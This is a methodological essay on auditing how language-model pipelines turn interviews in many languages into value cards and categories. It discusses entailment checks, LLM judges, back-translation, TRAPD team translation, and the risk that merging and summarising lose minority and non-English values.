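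The models altered some arguments and moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to fix only the grammar. The appendix makes this result look weaker. When the models received only the draft and the instruction to revise it for grammar, the average shift was between 0.010 and 0.013 in one embedding. When they also received the expert's comments, it rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Those comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as word choice, so the models had some reason to alter the content. The prompt for a "minimal" edit contained an instruction to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so it is not very surprising that it moved the essays about as far as a request to expand them did.

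So the experiment is good evidence that models asked to rewrite a text change it more than its author does, and weaker evidence that models asked only for corrections do the same. The first finding is more relevant, since turning a chat into a card is a rewrite. But the students were revising their own work, so they knew what they had meant and could leave alone any sentence they liked. The right comparison for a model that writes cards is a stranger, who might also have changed the essays a lot when rewriting them.

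### Automatic measures

Hand coding is too slow for comparing 80,000 interviews claim by claim. Three common software methods can do the comparison instead, but each makes predictable mistakes.

Embedding distance is the cheapest. The software converts both texts into embeddings and calculates

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

A large distance suggests that the meaning has changed, but embeddings respond largely to topic and vocabulary. "Charging interest is wrong" and "Charging interest is not wrong" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings can be close even though the speakers disagree. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this negation blindness. A large distance can also be a false alarm, because the embedding of a faithful one-line summary can be far from that of the long, rambling answer it summarizes.

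Entailment tests use a model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If a claim in the card doesn't follow from the source record, the elicitation model probably added it. An auditor can also run the test in the other direction to find claims in the source record that the elicitation model probably dropped or changed.

Testing whether a participant's words imply the model's card gives very different results from testing whether the card implies the participant's words. "I would ask his grandfather to speak to him" implies that she would ask somebody to speak to him, so a vague card easily passes the first test. The second test detects the missing grandfather, but it also flags every detail that any summary would leave out.

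Entailment can also depend on cultural knowledge. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Dan, who buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall. It doesn't follow that he bought bedding, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. A model that lacks this fact will get the answer wrong however well it reasons. In a values audit, such a gap could make a test reject an accurate card. If the Hindi-speaking mother's card had mentioned "an elder on the father's side", a model that didn't know what *dada* means might have marked the phrase as an invention.

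The third option is a model judge, a language model prompted to judge whether the second text is faithful to the first. It can handle negation and paraphrase better than a distance score, and it can explain its verdict. But its verdict may change when only the language changes. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models judge parallel versions of reference answers in 25 languages. All of these answers should have counted as correct, but GPT-4o accepted only 66% of the reference summaries, and its verdicts on the same summary often differed between languages.

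Agreement between languages, averaged over models and tasks, had a kappa of about 0.3. This is partly because, again, kappa can be low when one outcome is rare. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers in one question-answering task but had a kappa of only 0.14, because there were so few rejections to agree about. However, Llama 3.3 accepted just 54% of the reference translations and had a kappa of 0.15, which reflects real inconsistency between languages.

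A judge may also miss what the model that wrote the card missed, especially if they are the same model. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that most relied on a single judge and tended to trust it too much.

### How the measures do outside English

*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test in Indian languages. It compares 29 automatic measures with the ratings of two native speakers in each of six languages: Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. For the faithfulness of summaries, the highest correlation with the speakers' ratings was about 0.26, reached by both the best model judge and a simple count of overlapping word pairs. The correlation was 0.13 for LaBSE, a multilingual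 embedding model, and 0.05 for LASER, another such model.

A correlation of 0.26 means that the measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's ratings, which is not enough to judge an individual card. But the figures may slightly understate the measures' accuracy. Many of the measures compared a machine's summary with one professional summary of the same article, so an accurate summary that picked different facts would score badly. An audit would compare the card with the source record itself. The human ratings were also imperfect, as the two Hindi speakers' scores for faithfulness correlated at only 0.53, compared with 0.85 for Gujarati.

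Kulkarni and his colleagues also planted errors in good texts to see whether the scores would fall. They focused on COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. When they negated a verb, COMET's score dropped sharply in Tamil and Telugu but hardly moved in the other four languages. An audit using COMET could therefore catch a reversed opinion in a Tamil speaker's card and miss the same reversal in a Hindi speaker's.

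It is also hard to predict which languages will cause trouble. In Kulkarni and colleagues' translation tests, the measures matched human ratings least well in Hindi and best in Telugu, even though Hindi has far more text online. But in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the best embedding model overall was most accurate in Hindi and less accurate in Bengali and Arabic. The tasks and models differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that a measure that works in one language will work in another.

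Chomphooyod and colleagues tested 17 models on entailment, using 2,160 examples from eight Southeast Asian countries, each in English and a local language. On the ordinary examples, the models averaged about 82 out of 100 in the local languages and 84 in English. On a harder set, they averaged about 70 in both. The researchers built the harder set by discarding and rewriting examples that a standard entailment model could solve, so its results exaggerate how often models would fail on everyday text. Most of the examples are also about things like food, landmarks and companies, not values.

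Their error breakdown is more useful. Even the best models got about 9 to 11% of the examples wrong in both languages, which points to missing knowledge rather than poor command of the local language, so translating the source record into English wouldn't fix these errors. Giving a model a short summary of the relevant cultural topic helped somewhat, while asking it to reason step by step mostly didn't.

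Models may not always write less faithfully outside English. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found similar distributions of factual errors in English and Chinese summaries, and concluded that faithfulness depends on the model rather than the language. But both languages have enormous amounts of training data, so this is weak evidence about Khmer or Telugu. A summary can also get every fact right and still leave out why a participant cares about something.

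Unequal accuracy is a particular problem for this kind of audit, because the test itself can create the pattern that the auditor is looking for. Suppose the pipeline seriously distorts 10% of American cards and 10% of Indonesian ones. An entailment test has a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, meaning that it flags 80% of the real distortions. But its false-alarm rate, the share of faithful cards that it wrongly flags, is 5% for the Americans and 20% for the Indonesians. It will flag

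- Americans: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%
- Indonesians: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%

The pipeline would seem to distort Indonesian cards twice as often, even though it treats both groups the same. Lower sensitivity for the Indonesian group could just as easily hide a real difference.

An auditor can only rule this out by checking the measure against human codes in every language and group that the audit compares. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers using model judges need to validate both the judge and the prompt for each language. Until somebody has done that, the sensible use for these measures is to choose which cards people read first, with a random sample of unflagged cards added to show what the measures miss.

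### What the source record leaves out

Even perfect coders can compare only the words in the source record and the card. A Japanese employee might write that the boss's request was *chotto muzukashii*, "a little difficult", which in that setting usually means no. If the card then describes someone who weighs how difficult a task is, a literal-minded coder would mark the claim as kept. The mother's reason for choosing the boy's grandfather is even harder to check because she never stated it. If the card leaves it out, a coder has no claim in the source record to mark as dropped.

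This probably affects some groups more than others, since people differ in how much they expect a listener to fill in. It is hard to say how well models infer what people leave unsaid. Chomphooyod and colleagues compared examples that named the relevant cultural concept with examples that left it unstated. In the local languages, Google's Gemma 3 scored 77.4 when the concept was named and 76.5 when it was not. The difference is very small, but a fact about noodles is presumably easier to infer than a family's reasons for deferring to a grandfather.

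Like the shift measure, the comparison does not separate what participants would have said on their own from what the interviewer led them to say. Suppose the chatbot had asked the mother whether she wanted her son to find his own motivation, and she had answered "yes, of course, I want him to be motivated". Her answer would be part of the source record, and coders would label the card's main claim "kept" instead of "added". Coders can mark claims that first appeared in the model's questions, which would at least show how much of a card rests on them. Researchers would have to interview similar people with different questions to find out whether she would have mentioned motivation without being asked.

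## Back-translation

An auditor who doesn't read Hindi can't tell whether a Hindi question means what the researchers intended, or whether the Hindi card a participant approved matches the English one in the data set. Back-translation lets the auditor check without learning Hindi. One translator translates a text into another language, a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates it back, and the auditor compares the result with the original.

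Richard Brislin, a cross-cultural psychologist, set out back-translation in 1970, and *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) calls him its "father". The method has been very popular since. *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (Tyupa, 2011) cites reviews in which 38 of 47 studies of translated nursing questionnaires and 34 of 45 international marketing surveys used it. Brislin also wanted researchers to study how people responded to the two versions, and he later warned against using the method uncritically.

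Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg (1998), in *Questionnaires in translation*, explain that back-translation appeals to researchers who need to judge the quality of a translation they can't read. Researchers on a global values project are usually in that position. Anthropic's interviews were in 70 languages, and hardly any research team could read them all.

### Where a pipeline translates

A project that works in English and interviews people in Hindi may translate questions, answers and cards. Back-translation works differently for each.

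Survey researchers designed back-translation to check translated questions. One person translates an English question into Hindi, another translates it back, and the auditor compares the two English versions. This works for a fixed list of questions like Anthropic's, but not for follow-up questions that a chatbot composes in Hindi during the interview, because they have no English original.

When a participant answers in Hindi, the back-translation of her answer is also in Hindi, so an auditor who reads only English can't compare it with the original. The project must either find a Hindi reader, who doesn't have to know English, or show the back-translation to the participant herself. The auditor can read the English translation of her answer, but has no second English text to compare it with.

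Back-translation is probably most useful for cards. If the model writes a card in English and translates it into Hindi for the participant's approval, she never sees the English version that enters the graph. An English-speaking auditor can have the Hindi card translated back and compare it with the original. If the Hindi and English cards differ in meaning, the participant hasn't approved the card in the graph.

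### What a returned text proves

Auditors use back-translation to judge the outward translation, but the returned text is the product of two translations. An auditor therefore cannot infer from an unchanged text that the outward translation was faithful, or from a changed one that it contains an error.

Suppose that a model had kept the family's *izzat* in the Hindi-speaking mother's answer and translated it as "the family's honour". A back-translator would very likely return *izzat*, since each word is a standard translation of the other. The two Hindi texts would then match even if the English misled its readers. "Honour" might make an English reader think of personal integrity, as in "a man of honour", or of violence against daughters, as in "honour killing", when the mother was talking about her household's standing.

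Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg give a similar example from surveys. Back-translation can reproduce "Please enter your nationality" word for word even though the translated question means something else. In Russian, the usual word for nationality refers to a person's ethnic group, which Soviet passports listed separately from citizenship.

Sometimes the same English translation passes or fails depending entirely on the back-translator. The normal English translation of the mother's word *dada* is "grandfather". A translator putting "grandfather" back into Hindi has to choose between *dada*, the father's father, and *nana*, the mother's father. If they choose *dada*, the text comes back unchanged, although the English has lost a detail that may matter to her. If they choose *nana*, the auditor sees the wrong man in the story.

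A back-translation can also differ from the original when the translation is sound. In one of Tyupa's examples, a health questionnaire included the question "Have you felt very restless?" Two people independently translated the Ukrainian version back into English, one as "significant anxiety" and the other as "very concerned". The reviewer asked for a closer word, but the Ukrainian translator insisted that the existing one was adequate. Settling the disagreement requires someone who knows what the Ukrainian word suggests to Ukrainians, because comparing the English texts can't show that.

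### Back-translators who repair errors

A good translator tries to produce text that makes sense, so a back-translation can hide the faults it was meant to expose. According to Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg, Brislin had recognised by 1976 that a good back-translator will resolve problems that exist in the translation. Suppose a clumsy Hindi card tells a parent to let the boy "lift the weight of his work". A skilled back-translator may guess that this meant "take responsibility for his work" and write that. The auditor then sees a clear card and doesn't learn that the Hindi was clumsy.

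Language models do this too. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) measured how often, using operator manuals for farm machinery. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors, such as "should" in place of "must", in translations in 24 languages, with one error per passage. A small general-purpose language model then translated the passages back into English. Oksanen also trained the same model on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of planted errors still visible in the English.

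| Planted error | General model | After training on manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97 | 93 |
| Changed unit | 100 | 88 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70 | 60 |
| Obligation weakened | 94 | 30 |
| Negation removed | 85 | 66 |

One English manual said that used oil "must be collected". Oksanen's altered Estonian version weakened this to "should", but the trained model still translated it back as "must be collected". It had learned the usual wording of such manuals and used that instead of translating the text it was given. In versions with more training, only 17% of the weakened obligations remained visible. Yet the trained model's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 80.0 to 84.9. A developer who chose a back-translator by COMET score would therefore have chosen the worse one for an audit.

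The general model's results are fairly encouraging, because turning "must" into "should" is the kind of softening that a values audit is meant to catch. Oksanen also removed conditions, such as "after cleaning", from some instructions. His automatic scoring was unreliable for these, but when he read 19 of the back-translations, the omission was visible in every one. The Christian participant's restriction to fellow Christians was also a condition, so back-translation might well reveal a similar omission there.

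Machine manuals are much more repetitive than people's accounts of their values, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. But a model that has processed thousands of values cards could also learn what cards usually contain. An auditor would do better to use a model that wasn't trained on the project's cards.

Even when an error shows up in the back-translation, someone still has to notice it. Oksanen tried a model judge that compared the two English texts, and it treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as having the same meaning. Training also made weakened obligations harder to see in all 24 languages, by 10 to 85 percentage points depending on the language. A project that used such a back-translator to compare cultural groups could easily mistake a difference in the check's sensitivity for a difference in the cards.

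### The European Quality of Life Survey

The best-known test with real questionnaires uses the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey, which covered 34 countries. According to the *3rd European Quality of Life Survey Translation report* by the contractor, GfK EU3C, two local translators worked independently on each language, and a local project manager reviewed their versions. A separate agency then translated the final version back into English, using a spreadsheet in which the columns with the English original were hidden and locked. GfK EU3C compared the back-translation with the original and raised any problems with the project managers.

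The agency back-translated only new and modified questions. About half of the questionnaire came from earlier rounds, and local project managers reviewed the existing translations of those questions.

Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, used the records of this process for two comparisons. She first had additional people compare the same back-translations with the English original, to see whether they flagged the same problems as the official checkers. Their judgments were inconsistent, so an auditor's result depends partly on who compares the two English texts.

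Behr then compared the outcome with native speakers' checks of the actual translations. Back-translation had uncovered some problems, but it also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems. She considers the missed problems the more serious failing. The native speakers' checks aren't a perfect standard, since they may have missed some errors or objected to acceptable wording, but the native speakers were reading the text that respondents would hear.

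Behr and Hanke give an example of each outcome. Back-translation caught a real error when the English questionnaire's reference to charities' "campaigning" came back as "election campaigning", because the translator had used *Wahlkampf*, the German word for an election campaign. It missed a problem when "I have felt downhearted and depressed" came back as "I've felt low and depressed". That looks fine, but the German word was *depressiv*, which sounds more like an illness than a low mood. It raised a false alarm when "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looks odd in English even though the translation was acceptable.

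Checking the problems that back-translation flags can take a lot of work. Tyupa studied 37 health questionnaires (1,321 items) that a company had translated into Ukrainian and then back-translated by two people. Reviewers queried 43% of the items, and the company changed 10%, so roughly three in four queries led to no change. Some of those queries were probably about real problems that the translator talked the reviewer out of, so this isn't a false-alarm rate. The figures also don't show how many errors nobody queried.

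The company in Tyupa's study also told its back-translators to work literally on general items, such as instructions, and more freely on items about subjective matters, such as quality of life, since a word-for-word version of "I felt down" can be nonsense. But this gives back-translators the most freedom with feelings, attitudes and presumably values, where it is hardest to tell whether they have translated the text faithfully or corrected it. Behr and Hanke planned to instruct back-translators to document the translation without improving it, which seems the better rule for an audit.

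### Team translation

Many survey researchers now prefer to have people assess the translation in its own language. The European Social Survey developed a procedure for this called TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two translators write independent drafts and go through them with a reviewer, and an adjudicator decides where they disagree. The team then tries the questions on people from the target population and records its decisions, so that later users can see why it chose a particular word. Walde and Völlm, in *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, recommend it for psychiatric questionnaires because back-translation is poor at finding flaws and places where a text needs cultural adaptation.

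Pretesting can uncover problems that no comparison of texts would find. Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016), in *Assessment*, describe focus groups for the Spanish version of an American survey on sexual behaviour. Participants didn't know some of the terms for organs and acts, though nobody had previously considered those terms a problem. In Germany, debriefings after a survey on national identity confirmed that questions about "taking pride" in being German were problematic. Even when every word is translated correctly, such a question can mean something different to Germans than the English version means to Americans.

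Researchers later compared team translation with simple back-translation, using English questions from the International Social Survey Programme. Both methods started from the same first German translations, which contained 29 problems, such as mistranslations and poor wording. None of the 29 remained after team translation, but 22 remained after back-translation. The comparison covered one language pair and a small number of translators, but the difference is very large.

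The researchers then tested 15 of the questions in a web survey to see whether the wording affected people's answers. Only five showed significant differences between the two translations, and the researchers could clearly trace only one of those to an error that remained after back-translation. Many translation errors may therefore have little effect on survey averages. This is less reassuring for values cards, because the wording of a card is itself the result.

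TRAPD needs several qualified people for every language. A project could staff this for a fixed list of questions or for the few cards that end up guiding a model, but not for each of 80,000 interviews, so it could use TRAPD on only a sample of the answers.

### Asking questions of the returned text

Comparing two English texts by eye is slow, and Behr's checkers didn't agree. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) automates the comparison. A language model writes questions about the original English text and answers them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong. For a card about the homework, one question might be "Who should talk to the boy?" If the answer from the card is "his father's father" and the answer from the back-translation is "a relative", the auditor can check how the translation renders "his father's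 father".

To test the method, Ki and colleagues planted errors in translations of COVID-19 information from English into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. They classed five types of error as minor, such as misspellings, and three as critical: leaving something out, adding new meaning, and altering the meaning. They then scored the word overlap between the paired answers from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The average score was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for altered meanings, and the general pattern was the same in all five languages.

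Serious errors therefore often survived back-translation well enough to change the answers. But these scores don't give the share of errors that survived, because some questions concerned parts of the sentence that the error didn't affect. The scores were also very noisy, since about a third of the answers weren't identical even when the only error was a misspelling.

Ki and colleagues assume that good translation software will rarely mask an error and at worst will add new ones. Oksanen's results give reason to doubt this, because his general model failed to carry 30% of opposite words and 15% of removed negations back into English. But his model was small, and Google Translate, which Ki and colleagues used, may do better.

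Their list of minor errors is a bigger problem for a values audit. It includes replacing a word with a synonym and changing the strength of an adjective or adverb, as from "small" to "very small". Treating these changes as minor is reasonable for health information. In a statement of values, though, "love of family" might pass as a synonym for what a child owes their parents, and changing "very wrong" to "wrong" softens a stance. A tool tuned to ignore minor errors would miss two of the distortions the auditor is looking for.

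### What it does for the people who use it

Oksanen summarises several experiments in which people judged translations they couldn't read. Zouhar and colleagues (2021) gave 52 users back-translations of their text, which made them more confident but didn't improve their translations. Mehandru and colleagues (2023) had better results with physicians. One text, an instruction for a high-risk medicine, contained a critical error, which back-translation exposed more often than quality estimation (software that scores a translation without a reference version).

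In another experiment by the *AskQE* team, English speakers decided whether Spanish translations were good enough to share. Back-translation improved their decisions more than the other kinds of help did. They also over-relied on back-translation less than on a language model's explanations (7.2% against 13.3%).

These results are fairly consistent. A physician knows what a prescription should say, so they can spot a dangerous mistake when the text is translated back into English, but that doesn't tell them how to correct the Spanish. An auditor of values cards has less to check against, because there is no correct answer to what a stranger in Lucknow cares about. This also makes the extra confidence worrying, since a back-translation that looks right may persuade a team that it needn't ask anyone who speaks the language.

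*RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of careful back-translation in an AI project. The study asked 784 people in five languages how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. Claude translated the scenarios and survey materials from English. In a separate request, a model without access to the original translated them back, and one of the researchers reviewed each result.

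In addition to back-translation, a team member fluent in French read the early French translations and noticed that they had lost the conversational tone, so the team rewrote its translation prompts. The team also asked participants about the wording. Scenarios were about equally easy to understand in every language, but 18.9% of the Chinese group and 13.3% of the Hindi group often found the wording awkward or confusing, compared with 6.7% to 9.0% of the English, French and Spanish groups.

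Back-translation was poorly suited to detecting this awkwardness. The team used the same prompts in both directions, and the dialogue prompt asked for what a native speaker would say instead of a word-for-word translation. That is a sensible way to get natural Hindi, but in translating back to English it encourages the model to turn awkward Hindi into natural English.

### The distortions it can reach

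In a pipeline that keeps its translation and rewriting steps separate, the mother's answer would go through three changes:

Hindi answer → English translation → English card → Hindi card

Back-translation can test the first and last of these. If a translator leaves out a condition, weakens a duty or reverses an opinion, the error has a reasonable chance of showing in the back-translated text. Back-translation is much less likely to catch a concept replaced by a near equivalent, as when *izzat* becomes "honour".

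The middle step takes place entirely in English, so back-translation can't test it. This is where the grandfather could become "a trusted person" and *izzat* could disappear. If the Hindi card also says "a trusted person", and this is translated back as "a trusted person", the check has worked correctly even though the grandfather is still missing. In the American trial, the model dropped the Christian participant's restriction, but back-translation could not have detected this because there was no translation step. Back-translation also can't detect questions that steer a participant, merging, or values that never become cards.

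A model could also read the Hindi answer and write the English card in response to a single prompt. Translated back into Hindi, that card would differ from the mother's words in almost every line, and nobody could tell which differences came from translation and which from rewriting. A project can avoid this by storing a plain English translation of each answer before the model writes the card. Hindi readers could then check the translation, and English readers could compare it with the card claim by claim.

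## Checking merged values, categories and summaries

A pipeline can write and translate every card faithfully and still distort a group's values when it combines them. Suppose 95 Americans and five Indians describe how they would get a child to do his homework, and the model writes an accurate card for each person. All five Indian cards mention the family's *izzat*. If the model then merges the 100 cards into "Helping a child take pride in his work", the merged card omits little of what most of the Americans said, but it drops the *izzat* that made the Indian answers different. A claim-by-claim comparison of each person's words with their own card would miss this loss, because it happens after the cards are written.

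A pipeline can do the same thing by putting each person into a single category or by summarising many answers in a page of text. All of these steps have to discard some differences between people, so an auditor needs to find out which differences were lost and whose they were.

### How one card replaces another

In Moral Graph Elicitation, the pool of cards starts empty. If a participant's drafted card matches one already in the pool, the participant sees only the older card. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, only cards in the pool get transition stories and votes, so a value that the model wrongly merges cannot win support later.

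The way values are merged can depend on the order in which participants arrive. Imagine three people who sit in silence every morning: the first listens for God, the second listens to her conscience, and the third wants to calm down. The model might match the second person's card to either of the others, but not match the first and third to each other. If the second person arrives first, all three end up under her card. If they arrive in the order listed, the second joins the first person's card and the third starts a new one. A project that interviews Americans in March and Indians in June would fill the pool with American cards before any Indians were interviewed. An auditor can test for this by rerunning the merging in several random orders and seeing which participants change cards.

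When the team checked the merged cards with participants afterwards, 95% felt that theirs represented them well. That is encouraging, but an overall figure can hide poor results for a small group. The model merged roughly 400 people's cards into someone else's, so the other 5% would be about 20 people. If a similar trial included 25 people from one small community, 20 of them could feel that their cards didn't represent them well, and the overall figure would still be 95%.

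The most thorough check is to trace each final value back to every source record beneath it. The American trial has about six records per value on average, so one person could read them all in about a week. The reader marks each record that the final card fails to express, then counts the marks by group. Klingefjord and colleagues want it to be easy to verify which people share a value and where that group's boundaries lie. The check only works if the project stores every link between cards, including links to drafts that participants never saw.

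### Having people sort the cards

Someone who has already read the final card will tend to find it in every record. To avoid this, a project can give people the original drafts and ask them to put cards that express the same value into piles, without showing them the model's clusters. The auditor then looks at the pairs of cards that the model merged:

false-merge rate = merged pairs that most sorters kept apart ÷ all merged pairs

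If the rate is 10% for pairs of American cards and 40% for pairs that include an Indian card, the merging is probably distorting Indian values. The auditor should also count the pairs that the sorters grouped but the model kept separate, because splitting one group's shared value into several cards divides its votes.

Human sorters are an imperfect standard because they disagree with each other. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) used three data sets in which people had matched arguments to short "key points", a similar task. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.50 to 0.82 in one data set and was 0.61 in another. In the third, a public consultation on COVID-19 policy, it was only 0.35 on an adjusted version of the measure. A model that disagrees with the sorters about as often as they disagree with each other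 hasn't clearly made a mistake. As with human card writers, at least some of the sorters should come from the participants' own community.

Van der Meer and colleagues found that the systems they tested did worse on arguments that few people had made. These were older models, including an early ChatGPT, so the size of the effect may have changed. The researchers also warn that some methods discard any argument that matches no key point, which could remove minority opinions altogether. Moral Graph Elicitation avoids this by creating a new entry for an unmatched card.

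### One category per person

Anthropic allowed only one category of hope per person, so if someone had two hopes, only one was counted. It set no such limit on worries, and people voiced 2.3 on average. The "financial independence" category, which hid many East Asian respondents' sense of filial piety, included 15% of people in East Asia and 9.7% worldwide.

The category definitions cover some family ties better than others. "Time freedom" explicitly includes being present with family or friends, which fits a Mexican engineer who wants to leave work on time to pick up the kids. "Financial independence" lists income, investments and passive income but doesn't mention family. The Korean respondent who wants to pay for their parents' retirement fits this category, although its name almost suggests the opposite of supporting family.

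Anthropic then combines the categories further and writes that roughly a third of the hopes are about "making room for life" through more time, money or mental bandwidth. The shares for time freedom, financial independence and life management add up to 34%, so this third presumably includes the Korean respondent. Each step seems reasonable, but together they turn a duty to one's parents into a wish for more room in one's own life.

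Anthropic's researchers noticed the family motive by reading what people had said, which is a good reason to read the responses. But they report only that people "often" made the connection, without a count or a comparison with other regions. Claude also selected the representative quotations, so a model may have influenced what the researchers read.

An auditor should instead draw interviews at random from each category in each region. If a share *p* of the interviews contains some motive, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* interviews is

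1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a motive appears in 5% of interviews, an auditor who reads 59 randomly chosen interviews has a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Anthropic reports nine categories of hopes and 12 regions, so reading 59 interviews for each category in each region would mean reading at most about 6,400, or 8% of the total. An auditor with less time could start with the categories that are unusually common in one region.

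Checking how often people and the classifier agree is also useful, but only if the project reports agreement by group. For an earlier study of Claude conversations, Anthropic had people label some conversations by hand in pilot tests, and revised its definitions until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. A classifier could meet that standard while agreeing with people on only 40% of the interviews from a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, if it agreed with them on 85% of the rest.

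### Whose opinions a summary leaves out

A summary can closely match a set of opinions overall and still suppress the minority ones, according to earlier research that *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes. An auditor therefore has to score the summary against each person's opinion and compare the average scores between groups.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* did this on a large scale with the DeliberationBank data set. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions about topics such as tariffs, tipping and refugees. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on criteria that included how well it reflected their perspective.

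The researchers first tested whether language models could replace these human raters. When general-purpose models received the same instructions, their ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4. A small model trained on the human ratings did better, at about 0.48 on average. Its lead in judging how well a summary represented someone was smaller when GPT-5 received five worked examples (0.50 for the small model, 0.42 for GPT-5).

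On two new topics, phones in schools and flexible work, the trained judge's correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. These figures may slightly understate the judges' accuracy, because only one person rated each summary against each opinion and the consistency of the human ratings is unknown.

The researchers then used the trained judge to score summaries by 18 models. For two of the questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries scored lower for representing the opinions of people who said yes. The gap reached 0.08 on the question about tariffs and about 0.02 on an open question about how AI had changed people's lives. A gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the human raters' five-point scale and is roughly as large as the difference between the best and worst models.

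The researchers also looked for minority views statistically, by converting the opinions into embeddings and picking out those unusually far from their neighbours. These opinions also scored lower, by about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of people of the same relative size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

Some people felt they were in a minority and some had statistically unusual opinions, but fewer than 10% of those in either group were in both. One person who felt outnumbered had written, like many others, that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. Another made the very unusual argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't feel in a minority. An audit that looks for only one of these groups will miss most of the other.

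The main weakness is that the trained judge, not people, measured all these gaps. If the judge is worse at recognising unusual opinions, it would give them low scores even when the summary includes them. The random groups can't rule this out. Ratings from people who hold minority views would be much better evidence.

Every participant lived in the United States, and the study didn't compare cultural groups. The tendency to overlook rare opinions probably carries over to cultural differences, since an Indian view in a mostly American pool is rare in the same way, but the size of the gap may not. The study also doesn't show what happens when a group's view is common but the summary has no good word for it, as with *izzat*. The trained judge shouldn't score Hindi interviews without new tests, because it did badly even on American opinions about phones in schools.

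### Speakers in the European Parliament

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, compared groups of speakers directly. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then reconstructed what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and software compared the reconstruction with the original speech. Speech content missing from the reconstruction counts as omission, and reconstructed content that the speech doesn't support counts as misrepresentation.

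Scoring each speaker separately makes a similarity score much more sensitive to swapped opinions. In a toy debate about buying doughnuts, swapping two speakers' opinions lowered an ordinary similarity score only from 0.79 to 0.72, while the speaker-by-speaker score fell from 0.77 to 0.50. But the speaker-by-speaker method still penalises harmless rewording, since it gave an accurate paraphrase only 0.56.

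When summarising a whole debate at once, most models represented those who spoke in the middle least well. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference, but having them summarise each speech first and then combine the summaries helped. Even with this stepwise method, speakers of languages other than English were represented less well, and most models included more of what left-of-centre parties said. With one model, the gap between parties became measurable only after the stepwise method reduced the effect of speaking order.

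The language gap is hard to interpret. It also appeared when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that those translations may have lost information, and acknowledge that their scoring software has trouble with smaller languages. The software compared each reconstruction with the speech in its original language, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. This scoring problem affects the party gap less directly, although the analysis adjusted for speaking order but not for language.

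In a values project, it is sensible to shuffle the interviews so that no country's interviews are always in the middle of the model's input. Order may not matter much, since the DeliberationBank researchers found no consistent effect in the two models they checked, but shuffling takes almost no effort. An auditor could also adapt the reconstruction test by giving people only a summary of each country's interviews, asking them what the participants value, and comparing their answers with the source records.

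### When a loss is unfair

Any summary, whether a person or a model writes it, has to drop something. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, call the step from a Moral Graph interview to a few values "very lossy compression". They also think civil servants' analysis of public consultations is probably lossy and biased, because people can't reliably process that much text. So an auditor can't call a data set unfair just because someone's value is missing.

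One reasonable minimum standard comes from work by Fish and colleagues that Lazar and Manuali discuss. If a group's share of the participants is large enough to deserve an entry, and its members agree closely enough with each other, the output must not leave the group out. With *n* participants and *k* entries, "large enough" can mean *n*/*k* people, which is about six for the American trial's 85 values and about 8,900 for Anthropic's nine categories. Of its roughly 10,000 respondents in East Asia, Anthropic placed 15% in "financial independence". Even if all 1,500 had been thinking of their parents, they would have been too few for their own category by this standard.

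This answer depends on which people you count. In a study of Koreans alone, the same motive might easily deserve a category. If a company is using the results to decide how its model should talk to Koreans, it makes more sense to count within Korea than across 159 countries. Another approach is to favour rare views, however few people hold them. One definition of fairness in *WARP* (2026) does this by rewarding answers that cover more distinct viewpoints, even if rare ones get disproportionate space. That would protect the Korean respondents, but it could also give one person's eccentric value as much room as one that thousands of people share.

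A loss is also unfair if two values are equally common in the source records but the one from a favoured group survives more often. To test this, an auditor can calculate, for each group,

coverage = people whose main value has a matching entry ÷ all people in the group

and compare groups on values of similar frequency. Shuffling the group labels at random many times shows how large a gap chance alone would produce.

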